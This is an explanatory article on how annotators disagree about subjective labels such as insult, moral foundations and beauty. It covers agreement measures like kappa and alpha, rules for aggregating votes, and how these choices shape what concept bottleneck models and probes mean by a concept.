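# Annotator disagreement on subjective labels and its effect on concept-based models

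## Labels, agreement measures, concept bottlenecks and probes

Annotators are the people who label text or images for a machine-learning dataset. They are often paid crowd workers and sometimes specialists. Annotator disagreement occurs when they give the same item different labels. On many tasks this is rare. *Data annotations as pedagogical hints* (Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two questions about the same four pictures: annotators typically agree on whether the animal is a cat or a dog, but often disagree on whether it is calm, neutral or playful. Labels such as "offensive", "immoral" and "beautiful" resemble "playful" in this respect.

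Subjective labels are a particular difficulty for concept-based models. These models express part of a neural network's computation in familiar terms, such as "insult" or "threat", so that people can inspect it. Building one requires examples of each concept from annotators. When annotators disagree about what counts as an insult, the developer has to decide how to handle their conflicting answers, and that decision determines what "insult" means in the model.

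### From ten answers to one label

*Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) discusses an online comment that congratulates another user on "another great 'zinger'" and adds "You're an amusing fellow." One annotator might read this as harassment, while another might find it sardonic but not rude. Dutta and colleagues consider both readings valid, so more careful annotators would not necessarily agree.

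Civil Comments is a widely used collection of comments from a hosting platform that closed in 2017. Crowd workers rated 1.8 million of these comments for toxicity and, according to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), also answered questions about subtypes such as insult, threat and identity attack. About ten annotators saw each comment, though more than 100 saw some. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) describes the published value for each category as the fraction of annotators who said yes. If the "zinger" comment went through this process, and six of ten annotators called it toxic and four called it an insult, it would have a toxicity value of 0.6 and an insult value of 0.4.

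Many classifiers need yes-or-no labels, so their developers apply a threshold to the scores. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) labels a comment toxic if its score is 0.5 or higher and non-toxic otherwise. The "zinger" comment gets a 1 for toxicity, as does a comment with a score of 0.83. Under the same threshold its insult label would be 0, although four in ten annotators saw an insult. The machine-learning library TensorFlow distributes a copy of a sister dataset, made up of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, in which the labels are already binary. According to TensorFlow, each toxicity, insult or threat label is 1 if the majority of annotators assigned it and 0 otherwise. Someone who downloads that copy cannot tell a narrow vote from a unanimous one. The two rules also treat ties differently, since a five-to-five split counts as toxic under the 0.5 threshold but is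 not a majority.

Aggregation means reducing several annotators' labels to one, most commonly by majority vote. A developer can also train on a soft label, which records the share of annotators who gave each answer, such as 0.6. Or the developer can keep each annotator's labels and train a per-annotator model, which predicts how a particular annotator would label an item.

### Agreement beyond chance

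Dataset builders usually report how far their annotators agreed. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It overstates how well they agree when one label is rare. Suppose Ana and Ben read the same 100 posts and each mark 10 as offensive, but only 5 of those posts are the same. Their raw agreement is 90%, even though they agree on only 5 of the 15 posts that at least one of them marked as offensive.

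| | Ben: offensive | Ben: not offensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: offensive | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Ana: not offensive | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 posts, so raw agreement is 0.90. Much of that would arise even if each had picked ten posts blindly. The chance that both say "offensive" would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance that both say "not offensive" 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes a chance agreement of 0.82. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain the standard remedy: take the agreement found beyond chance and divide it by the agreement that was attainable beyond chance. Cohen's kappa does this with each annotator's own rate of using each label:

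kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If Ana and Ben picked posts at random, their lists would have one post in common on average. With one post in common, raw agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would be 0. With none in common, raw agreement would still be 0.80, but kappa would be −0.11.

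Kappa depends on how common the label is as well as on how far the lists overlap. If Ana and Ben had each marked 50 posts, with 45 in common, raw agreement would again be 0.90, but chance agreement would be only 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. Offensive material tends to be rare (about 8% of the comments in Civil Comments count as toxic), so raw agreement is a poor measure of how well annotators agree on it. In a single-author paper, Artstein gives a more extreme example from a search for mentions of gene renaming, where about 200 of 19,000 words qualify. Two annotators who marked completely different sets of 200 words would still agree that 98% of the text was irrelevant.

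Cohen's kappa suits two annotators who label everything. Crowd datasets seldom look like that, since one group of ten labels this comment and a different group labels the next. Krippendorff's alpha copes with any number of annotators and with gaps in the table. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

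Alpha pools everyone's labels to calculate the chance term. Ana and Ben together produced 200 labels, 20 "offensive" and 180 "not offensive", and they disagree on 10 posts. Krippendorff's formula for yes-or-no labels gives 1 − (199 × 10) / (180 × 20), or about 0.447. This differs slightly from kappa because alpha corrects for small samples.

Alpha also handles ratings, such as a score for beauty from 1 to 5. If the scale has equal steps, the formula weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two ratings, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Alpha also depends on which type of scale is assumed. In Krippendorff's example with four observers and twelve items, it is 0.743 if the values are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

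Researchers decide by convention how much agreement is enough. Artstein and Poesio mention 0.67 as an accepted threshold in their field. Dutta and colleagues use a verbal scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". That range would include Ana and Ben, who each rejected half of the other's choices. Agreement on toxicity labels is often even lower. Dutta and colleagues found values of roughly 0.1 to 0.4 within groups of annotators.

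Artstein and Poesio interpret these coefficients on the premise that if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the data. They add that high agreement does not prove the labels are correct, because two observers can share a prejudice and both be mistaken. The "zinger" comment suggests a third explanation for inconsistency, which they leave out: competent annotators can give different but defensible answers to a clear question. A kappa of 0.44 is compatible with all three explanations, so it cannot be used on its own to distinguish carelessness from a real difference of view.

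### Concept bottleneck models

An ordinary toxicity classifier turns a comment into a probability through intermediate numbers that a reader can't interpret. A concept bottleneck model adds an intermediate layer that a reader can interpret. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the design its name and modern form, and credited earlier versions from 2009 that recognised faces and animals. A concept predictor, g, turns the input x into one score for each concept. A label head, f, then turns those scores into the output, so the prediction is f(g(x)) and the input can affect it only through the concept scores.

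In an example with invented numbers, a toxicity model uses two concepts, "insult" and "threat". For the "zinger" comment, the concept predictor returns 0.8 for insult and 0.1 for threat. The label head multiplies the insult score by 4 and the threat score by 5, adds the products and subtracts 2, which gives 1.7. The logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, converts this into a toxicity probability of 0.85. A moderator looks at the insult score, rereads the comment, decides it was friendly teasing and replaces the 0.8 with 0. The total falls to −1.5 and the probability to 0.18.

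Replacing a predicted concept score with a person's value is called an intervention. It can correct the model's output, and it also shows whether the model would still have labeled the comment toxic if it had not scored the comment as an insult.

To train such a model, a developer needs the comment, a label for each concept (the concept labels) and a label for the final output. Training then involves two losses, or measures of error. The concept loss compares the predicted scores with the concept labels, and the task loss compares the output with the output label. Koh and colleagues tried several ways of combining them. They trained the two parts independently, so that the label head learned from the annotators' concept labels. They trained them in sequence, so that the label head learned from the concept predictor's own scores. And they trained both parts jointly, minimising

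task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

where λ sets how much the concepts count. With a small λ, the concept scores can drift towards whatever helps the output.

The drift affects interventions. Koh and colleagues built bottlenecks that graded arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Replacing two predicted concepts with radiologists' values cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In a joint model with λ at 0.01, replacing predicted concepts with radiologists' values slightly increased the error, because the model's scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after. Koh and colleagues therefore treat an intervention's validity as dependent on how well the predicted concepts match the true ones. Their "true" values mostly came from a single radiologist rather than a consensus reading, which could be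 a problem for concepts on which readers disagree.

### Probes and concept directions

Most networks have no concept bottleneck. A researcher can still test whether a concept can be read from such a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each input, by training a small classifier on them. This classifier is called a probe, and training it leaves the network unchanged. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) sets out a widely used method for linear probes and tests it on image classifiers. The method also works for text.

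To find "insult" in a language model, a researcher first collects positive examples, which are comments labelled "insult", and negative examples, which Kim and colleagues' method selects at random. The researcher runs all of them through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer. Each comment is then a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. In the next step, described in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026), the researcher labels every positive point +1 and every negative point −1, and fits a linear classifier to separate them. The classifier consists of a vector v and a constant b, and it assigns a comment with activations a to the concept when v · a + b is above zero. The vector v is perpendicular to the flat boundary between the two groups and points towards the positive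 examples. It is the concept direction, which Kim and colleagues call a concept activation vector.

One can also use the direction v to test whether the concept influences the output. Kim and colleagues calculate how a class score changes when the activations move a tiny distance along v, and count the share of inputs in that class for which the score rises. This test is necessary because, as Labroo and colleagues point out, an accurate probe shows only that the network encodes a concept, not that it uses the concept.

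Only the examples define the concept. Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of images yields a vector, so they refit it, typically 500 times with new random negatives, and discard concepts whose results are unstable. Stable results do not establish what the vector means, however. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) observe that researchers name a vector after the label of its examples and assume that the label describes it completely, when a vector for "striped" may also encode "red". In a skin-cancer application, they found that the choice of negatives could substantially change a vector's meaning. An "insult" vector could plausibly shift in the same way if the negatives were rude remarks about the weather instead of random comments.

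Annotators' labels train the concept predictor in a bottleneck model, whereas a probe uses them only to fit a linear boundary through a network's existing activations. Perhaps for that reason, Koh and colleagues predicted concepts more accurately with bottlenecks. On a set of bird photographs labelled with attributes such as wing colour, linear probes on a standard network got about 9% of the concept labels wrong, and the bottlenecks about 3%. Probes also offer no obvious way to change one concept alone and see how the output changes. In both methods, though, the aggregation rule determines whether the "zinger" comment is used as an example of an insult or of a non-insult.

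### What the concept label fixes

In an opaque classifier, the only visible effect of a disputed label is on the output, but in a concept-based model the label also determines what a displayed concept score means. Suppose eight in ten people would call a certain kind of comment insulting. Majority votes from panels of ten would label about 97% of such comments as insults, so a well-fitted bottleneck trained on those labels would show a score near 0.97. The same bottleneck trained on soft labels would show 0.8. Both scores would appear under the heading "insult", and a moderator could not tell from the display that the first estimates the chance of a majority vote for "insult" and the second estimates the share of people who would call the comment insulting.

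When annotators disagree about a concept, a person's correction to its score is ambiguous too. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with bird photographs. A label head trained on the concept predictor's output learns what each score stands for only from that output. If the "curved beak" score actually follows other signs of the species, the label head will treat it as a clue to the species. When a person looks at the beak and corrects the score, the label head will not treat the correction as a fact about the beak. The paper did not test interventions directly and concerns stray visual cues, so it bears on split opinion only by analogy, though the analogy is close. A moderator among the two in ten who do not find a comment insulting may honestly set "insult" to 0, but the label head will treat that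 0 as it treats the score for comments that hardly anyone found insulting.

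## How far annotators agree on moral, offensive and aesthetic labels

The choice between a majority vote, a soft label and a per-annotator model matters only for items that annotators disagree on. Annotators often disagree on moral and offensive labels, and most published chance-corrected agreement scores for these labels fall between about 0.2 and 0.5. In several collections of aesthetic ratings, about half of the variation in scores remains after accounting for how well liked each picture is and how generous each rater is.

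### Moral labels

Many datasets of moral labels take their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each foundation has a virtue and a vice, such as care and harm, or loyalty and betrayal. An annotator reads a post and decides which of these virtues or vices it expresses, if any.

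The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus applies this scheme to 35,108 tweets. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one that warns of a race war being engineered in America and carries the hashtag #alllivesmatter. Two annotators labelled it "harm", and a third labelled it "care" and "fairness". All three therefore chose the care foundation, but they disagreed about whether the tweet expressed its virtue (care) or its vice (harm).

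In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) measured agreement across the whole corpus by calculating Krippendorff's alpha for each foundation over three labels (virtue, vice and absent). They count 23 trained annotators (Nguyen and colleagues give 13), with three to eight reading each tweet. Agreement was low to moderate, and noticeably lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness. Annotators chose a purity label in 9.3% of their judgments, but 22.3% of tweets had at least one annotator who chose it. The two percentages would be equal if annotators agreed perfectly, and the second would be roughly 30% if they had assigned the same number of purity labels at random.

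Agreement is no better for images. For *MoralCLIP*, Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025) recruited twelve annotators to check a classifier's moral labels for 200 images, with three annotators per batch of 50. They excluded one annotator whose answers hardly varied. Alpha was 0.417 for care, 0.397 for purity, 0.293 for loyalty, 0.217 for authority and 0.184 for fairness. Fairness had the lowest agreement here, although it was one of the two foundations with higher agreement on Twitter. The margins are wide (±0.145 for fairness and ±0.190 for purity), so the ranking may be partly due to chance.

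Agreement can depend more on the wording of the question than on the material. In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) studied "canceling", the public shaming of celebrities for conduct that people consider wrong. Their 57 annotators were students, activists and AI researchers, and about six of them labelled each of 2,094 YouTube comments on six controversies. The annotators' alpha was 0.501 when they judged whether the commenter was attacking, defending or neutral, but 0.222 when they rated how acceptable the comment was on a scale from 1 to 4.

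Lo and colleagues conclude that people agree more about what a commenter intends than about what is unacceptable. The answer format may explain part of the gap, since a four-point scale leaves more room for disagreement than three categories. But the same people answered both questions about the same comments, so careless annotators or obscure comments should have lowered agreement on both. These labels would therefore support a concept called "attacks the celebrity" much better than one called "unacceptable".

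### Training annotators to agree

Dataset builders can raise agreement by training annotators, but some warn against taking this too far. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) began with 27 undergraduate research assistants, who spent two months on lectures, readings and practice. Early on, the assistants discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed their labels. However, Trager and colleagues caution that focusing on maximising agreement can artificially inflate agreement scores and suppress natural variation in moral sentiment. They asked annotators to be consistent, but not to set aside their own beliefs and rely on stereotypes to agree more with their colleagues.

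They then chose five of the 27 to label most of the corpus, based partly on how well each agreed with the others. That selection probably raised agreement too, because an assistant with unusual but sincere moral views would have been less likely to be chosen.

The highest agreement scores for moral labels come from a Chinese dataset. In *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus*, Cao, Hu and colleagues (2024) had three trained undergraduates label 25,671 posts from the social network Weibo with ten moral categories or "non-moral". Kappa ranged from 0.45 for posts about people's livelihoods to 0.92 for posts about protecting animals. Cao and colleagues suggest that topics with high scores are more explicitly moral. But the annotators also discussed posts on which they disagreed until they reached a consensus, and the paper does not make clear whether kappa was calculated before or after those discussions.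 If it was calculated afterwards, the scores partly reflect agreement reached through discussion.

### Rare labels

Moral language is uncommon even on forums chosen for their moral content. At least three of the five annotators read each of the 16,123 comments in the Reddit corpus, and a majority found purity in only 323 of them, or 2%. Trager and colleagues report low values of Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, for most categories. They attribute the low values to the rarity of the labels and also report prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which shows medium to high agreement.

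The adjustment is simple. PABAK replaces the chance agreement in kappa's formula with the value it would have if both labels were equally common, which is 0.5:

PABAK = (raw agreement − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2 × raw agreement − 1

Ana and Ben, the two annotators in the earlier example, had a raw agreement of 0.90, a kappa of 0.44 and a PABAK of 0.80.

That may be a fairer summary of how often they agree, but posts that neither of them marked raise it a lot. Even if they had marked ten different posts each, their PABAK would be 0.60. The effect grows as the label gets rarer. Two annotators who each found purity in 2% of comments, but never in the same comment, would still agree on 96% of comments and have a PABAK of 0.92. A researcher who wants to train a probe for purity needs positive examples, and a high PABAK is no evidence that annotators would pick the same ones. Kappa is more relevant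 for that purpose, even though it is lower for rare labels.

Rarity might also explain the image study's result for fairness, which had the lowest alpha but the highest share of images on which annotators reached a consensus (94.6%, against 85.1% for care). Condez and colleagues point to cultural and ideological differences over fairness. But a rare label would produce this pattern, because annotators would agree that most images have nothing to do with fairness and seldom agree on the few that might.

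### Offensive and emotional labels

Agreement scores for offensive language are similarly low, both in the toxicity data that Dutta and colleagues examined and in other datasets. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement score of 0.46 for HateXplain, a widely used hate-speech dataset. It also cites a Cohen's kappa of 0.27 for GoEmotions, in which more than 80 annotators labelled texts with 27 emotions.

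The GoEmotions figure needs careful interpretation. Annotators chose from 27 emotions, so two of them can disagree by picking similar ones, and unweighted kappa counts this the same as a disagreement between joy and grief. Individual annotators also labelled anywhere from 3 to about 4,800 texts. Cohen's kappa compares two people at a time, so a single value for the dataset summarises many pairs, some of which may share very few texts.

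### Aesthetic scores

Researchers usually collect judgments of beauty as scores and average them, which hides how much raters disagree. In *Modeling, Quantifying, and Predicting Subjectivity of Image Aesthetics*, Jang, Lee and Lee (2022) compare two photographs from AVA, a collection of about 256,000 pictures from an online photography contest, each rated from 1 to 10. Both have a mean of about 5.92, but the scores for one cluster around the mean, while the scores for the other spread across the whole scale. When researchers use a yes-or-no label, they usually call a photograph pleasing if its mean is above 5. Both photographs therefore get the same label, though a large share of viewers would dispute it for the second.

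Even when viewers' scores for a photograph vary widely, they rarely split into two groups. Jang and colleagues tested the shape of the distributions and found a single peak for 94.56% of the photographs and two peaks for 5.14%. A mean and a measure of spread therefore describe the scores reasonably well for most photographs.

Researchers measure how much raters differ across a whole collection, such as a set of paintings rated from 0 to 100, by dividing the variance of the scores into parts.

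| | Abstract painting | Figurative painting | Rater's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Ben | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Painting's mean | 65 | 55 | 60 |

The overall mean is 60. Ana's scores average 10 points above it and the abstract painting's scores average 5 points above it, so her expected score for that painting is 75. She gave it 90. The remaining 15 points are the residual, the part of a score that neither the rater's generosity nor the picture's general popularity explains. Squaring each part and summing over all four scores gives 400 for generosity, 100 for popularity and 900 for the residual, so the residual is 64% of the total of 1,400. Most of the variation in this example comes from Ana preferring the abstract painting and Ben preferring the figurative one.

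Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, did this calculation for several public datasets. In LAPIS, where 553 raters scored 11,723 artworks from 0 to 100, the residual was 62% of the variance. In AADB, where 68 raters scored 9,958 photographs from 0 to 5, the residual was 46%, and the photographs' mean scores accounted for another 46%. In EVA, where 175 raters scored photographs from 0 to 10, the residual was 49%, and the photographs' mean scores accounted for 26%.

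AADB may understate how much people disagree about photographs. Only about five people rated each one, so the mean score still reflects much of their individual taste. If more people had rated each photograph, some of the variation attributed to general popularity in AADB would probably move into the residual.

The residual also contains noise, because people are not fully consistent. In another dataset Higashi analysed, 129 raters, mainly university students in Japan and China, scored some images twice. Their two sets of scores correlated at only about 0.6. But a substantial part of the residual in LAPIS is stable taste. Higashi split the artworks into two halves and measured how much each rater preferred abstract to figurative art in each half. The two measurements correlated at 0.96.

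### Causes of disagreement

None of the agreement scores for moral and offensive labels separates noise from taste in this way. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, reviewed research on toxicity labels and sorted the causes of disagreement into four groups:

- differences between raters, including their language skills, training, culture, personal standards and ways of working
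- problems with the comment itself
- unclear descriptions of the task
- true randomness

The category for differences between raters includes both people who misread an English idiom and people who understand the comment but have a stricter idea of what is toxic. A developer would want to remove the misreadings but might want to keep the stricter judgments. Zhang and colleagues therefore also separate disagreement that shrinks when raters get more context, expertise or time from disagreement that does not. They think a toxicity dataset should record the disagreement that remains.

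This suggests testing whether annotators converge when they are given more information. Cao and colleagues' annotators often disagreed because the meaning of a Chinese post can depend on its tone and context, and more context would presumably have settled some of those cases. Lo and colleagues' canceling study comes closer to this test, because its annotators read a summary of each controversy and watched a news report about it before labelling any comments. Their low agreement on acceptability is therefore more likely to come from different moral standards than from missing background. The study doesn't prove this, however, because it had no comparison group that worked without the summary and the video.

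### Different rules for the same votes

Most dataset builders reduce the votes to one label, but their rules differ. Trager and colleagues accept a label if at least half of a comment's annotators chose it. About four in ten of their comments had four annotators, so a two-two tie was enough to accept a label for those comments. Cao and colleagues require two votes out of three and keep only the most significant label for each post. Some texts in AfriHate, a dataset of hate speech in African languages, also had four annotators. Belay and colleagues report that its builders resolved ties by giving "hate" priority over "abuse" and "neutral".

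Nguyen and colleagues went furthest by counting a moral foundation as present if at least one annotator had chosen it. They used this rule to train Mformer, a classifier that detects moral foundations in text. They argue that annotators rely on quick intuitions and are more likely to miss a moral concern than to see one that isn't there. They also wanted to avoid the large loss of training data that a majority vote would cause. A majority vote would label the tweet about a race war as an example of care alone, but their rule also labels it as an example of fairness.

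Because Nguyen and colleagues used the Reddit corpus as well, one can compare the two rules on nearly the same comments. (Their copy had 17,886 comments instead of 16,123.)

| Foundation | At least half the annotators | One annotator is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 12.6% | 26.5% |
| Authority | 6.5% | 19.2% |
| Loyalty | 3.7% | 11.1% |
| Purity | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The one-vote rule doubles the number of comments labelled as care and multiplies the number labelled as purity by almost five. If a researcher trained one purity probe on each set of labels, about four in five of the one-vote probe's positive examples would be negative examples for the other probe.

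## The case for one label: majority vote and stricter definitions

Since the rule for counting votes can change so many labels, a developer who wants one label per comment needs a reason to choose a particular rule. Defenders of the single label argue either that disagreement is error, which a vote can remove, or that it is a sign of a poorly defined concept, in which case they recommend writing a stricter definition and training annotators to apply it.

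### Voting as error correction

Suppose a comment either contains a threat or doesn't, and each annotator judges this correctly with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three annotators are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If annotators are each right with probability 0.7 and err independently, a majority of five is right with probability 0.837, and a majority of eleven with probability 0.922. A developer can therefore improve accuracy by paying for more labels. This works for many mistakes in concept labels. If a tired annotator misses the last line of a long post, two others will usually outvote the mistake.

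The calculation assumes that annotators are right more often than they are wrong. If each is right with probability 0.4, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time, and larger panels do worse. The calculation also assumes that their mistakes are independent. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes a project where annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, so adding more annotators would have done little to correct the omissions.

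A plain vote also gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to correct for this in medical records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and no one knows the true answers. Their method estimates each person's error rates from the answers alone. For insults, it could start with the majority votes as provisional labels and calculate how often each annotator says "insult" when the provisional label is "insult" and when it is not. It would then use those rates to recalculate the probability that each comment is an insult, and repeat the two steps until the estimates barely change.

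Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which the method overturns a two-to-one vote. In the version below, their two categories are "insult" and "not an insult", and one comment in five is an insult.

| | Says "insult" when it is one | Says "insult" when it isn't | Vote on this comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.75 | 0.40 | insult |
| Ben | 0.65 | 0.30 | insult |
| Cleo | 0.90 | 0.20 | not an insult |

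For each possible truth, the method multiplies how common it is by the chance of each annotator's vote:

insult: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

not an insult: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the comment is an insult is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 0.11. The probability is low because insults are uncommon, Ana and Ben often see them where there are none, and Cleo rarely misses one. An annotator who says "insult" 90% of the time, regardless of the comment, has no effect on the result.

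How much Dawid and Skene's method improves on majority vote depends on how bad the worst annotators are. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of them adversarial, with five labels per product. Majority vote recovered 87.3% of the true labels, and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 94.4%. When mediocre annotators replaced the two adversaries, the advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. Product categories have correct answers, so the simulation has no bearing on labels that may lack them.

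### When a panel samples opinion

Now suppose that nobody makes a mistake. Everyone understands the "zinger" comment, but 60% of the population consider it friendly teasing and 40% consider it an insult. The same formula gives the chance that a panel of three returns the larger group's answer:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

| Panel size | Right answer, if each annotator is right 70% of the time | Larger group's answer, if the population splits 60 to 40 |
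|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 68.3% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 75.3% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | about 98% |

Larger panels make fewer errors when there is a right answer, but divided opinion is not an error that a larger panel can remove. More than a third of three-person panels would call the comment an insult because of who happened to be on them, and two such panels would give it the same label only 54% of the time. A very large panel would almost always call it teasing, but that label would show only which view is more common.

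A single round of votes, like a kappa score, cannot show whether annotators made mistakes or hold different views. Annotators who are each right 60% of the time produce the same vote counts as a population that splits 60 to 40. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) recommends asking the same annotators again later, since people who guessed will change their answers more often than people with a settled view. The paper cites a search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers that found only 56 reporting such a check. Asking again can still miss consistent mistakes, because someone who misunderstands an idiom will probably misunderstand it the second time.

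Dawid and Skene's method also assumes one true answer per item, so it doesn't solve the problem of divided opinion. If three of ten annotators have a stricter standard for insults, the method will estimate a high rate of false alarms for them and discount their votes. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated a similar case with 150 annotators, a fifth of them from a minority group, and five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method and three related methods still recovered the majority's answers but lost more of the minority's.

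Their alternative, NUTMEG, discounts careless annotators but estimates a separate answer for each group. In the simulations, it recovered most of both groups' answers. It requires a record of which group each annotator belongs to, and many labels per item when a group is small. Five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a group that made up 30% of the annotators, but a group of 10% would have needed more than fifteen. On real data, NUTMEG's labels produced better models of politeness ratings but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suggest that disagreements about offensiveness did not follow the demographic groups used in the study.

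These simulations don't show how much real disagreement is error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human judgments of chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely mistakes. Labelling insults is a different task, but if the proportion were similar, correcting errors would justify a majority vote for only a minority of disputed comments.

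### Writing a rule

Annotators can also disagree because they are answering different questions. When asked whether a comment is an insult, one annotator may consider what the writer intended, another how most people would take it, and a third how it would feel to receive it. Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions for such cases. They cite evidence that managers often instead treat widespread disagreement as carelessness and refuse to pay the annotators. More contentiously, they suggest better instructions even when disagreement comes from annotators' values.

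In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) ask dataset builders to choose between descriptive and prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, people give their own opinions, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply the one view set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. A social media company that has to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, so it treats disagreement between annotators as a fault and looks for the cause.

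Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Every annotator labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

- The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.20.
- The prescriptive group answered whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, and had detailed guidelines. Their kappa was 0.78.
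- A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition. Their kappa was 0.15.

The detailed guidelines made a difference, but the short definition had no measurable effect. The control group's disagreements resembled those of people giving personal opinions. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) examined 135 hate-speech datasets and found that 23 reported no definition at all. A majority vote in such a dataset doesn't properly survey opinion or apply a known rule.

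Berlin and Swanda (2026), two researchers at Cisco, make the strongest recent case for long definitions in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They wrote a definition of harassment of more than 300 lines, and similar documents for hate speech and non-violent crime. When language models applied these instead of one-paragraph definitions, disagreement between models fell by a factor of up to 57.

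People agreed with each other less often than language models did when using the same documents. On 392 test conversations, three human annotators were not unanimous about non-violent crime in 30% of cases, compared with 8% for three language models. The gap was much smaller for harassment (4.3% compared with 3.8%) and hate speech (2.3% compared with 1.4%). Berlin and Swanda argue that nobody can hold such a long document in mind, so people fall back on their own judgment.

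A strict rule can also pull a concept away from what people mean by it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes an older study that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers aimed for high agreement and got it, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would recognise as a measure of violence. For concepts of this kind, Kraus and Kroll recommend relying on people's ordinary understanding and expecting them to disagree.

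### Hate and offence

Kraus and Kroll count identifying sexist language among the tasks that depend on personal beliefs. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) reject that view in *Subjective Isms?*, arguing that researchers have confused hate with offence. Offence is a personal reaction, and only the annotator knows how strong it is. Racism and sexism, however, rest on stereotypes that a culture shares and outsiders can document, so a statement can express one whether or not a particular reader minds it.

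Cercas Curry and colleagues give the example of the claim that women need to be protected. Many readers would find it harmless or even kind, but it expresses a stereotype about women. If half the annotators say it isn't sexist because it doesn't offend them, the researchers recommend labelling the stereotype and the offence separately, rather than treating the split as two valid views of sexism. A developer following this advice would train two concepts, and only the one for stereotypes would need a single answer.

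Cercas Curry and colleagues' argument supports having one answer, but not choosing it by majority vote. They think that people without the relevant experience often fail to recognise prejudice, and that guidelines cannot make up for this. If a minority of annotators who have experienced misogyny disagree with a majority who haven't, the minority may be right. The researchers therefore want dataset builders to recruit annotators with that experience and to let others decline to label an item.

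They support this with earlier findings that white annotators were far worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. But those findings show a difference in skill only if the Black annotators' answers are correct. That is plausible for a coded slur whose history one can look up, but harder to establish for a borderline joke. Cercas Curry and colleagues accept that cultural norms have fuzzy boundaries.

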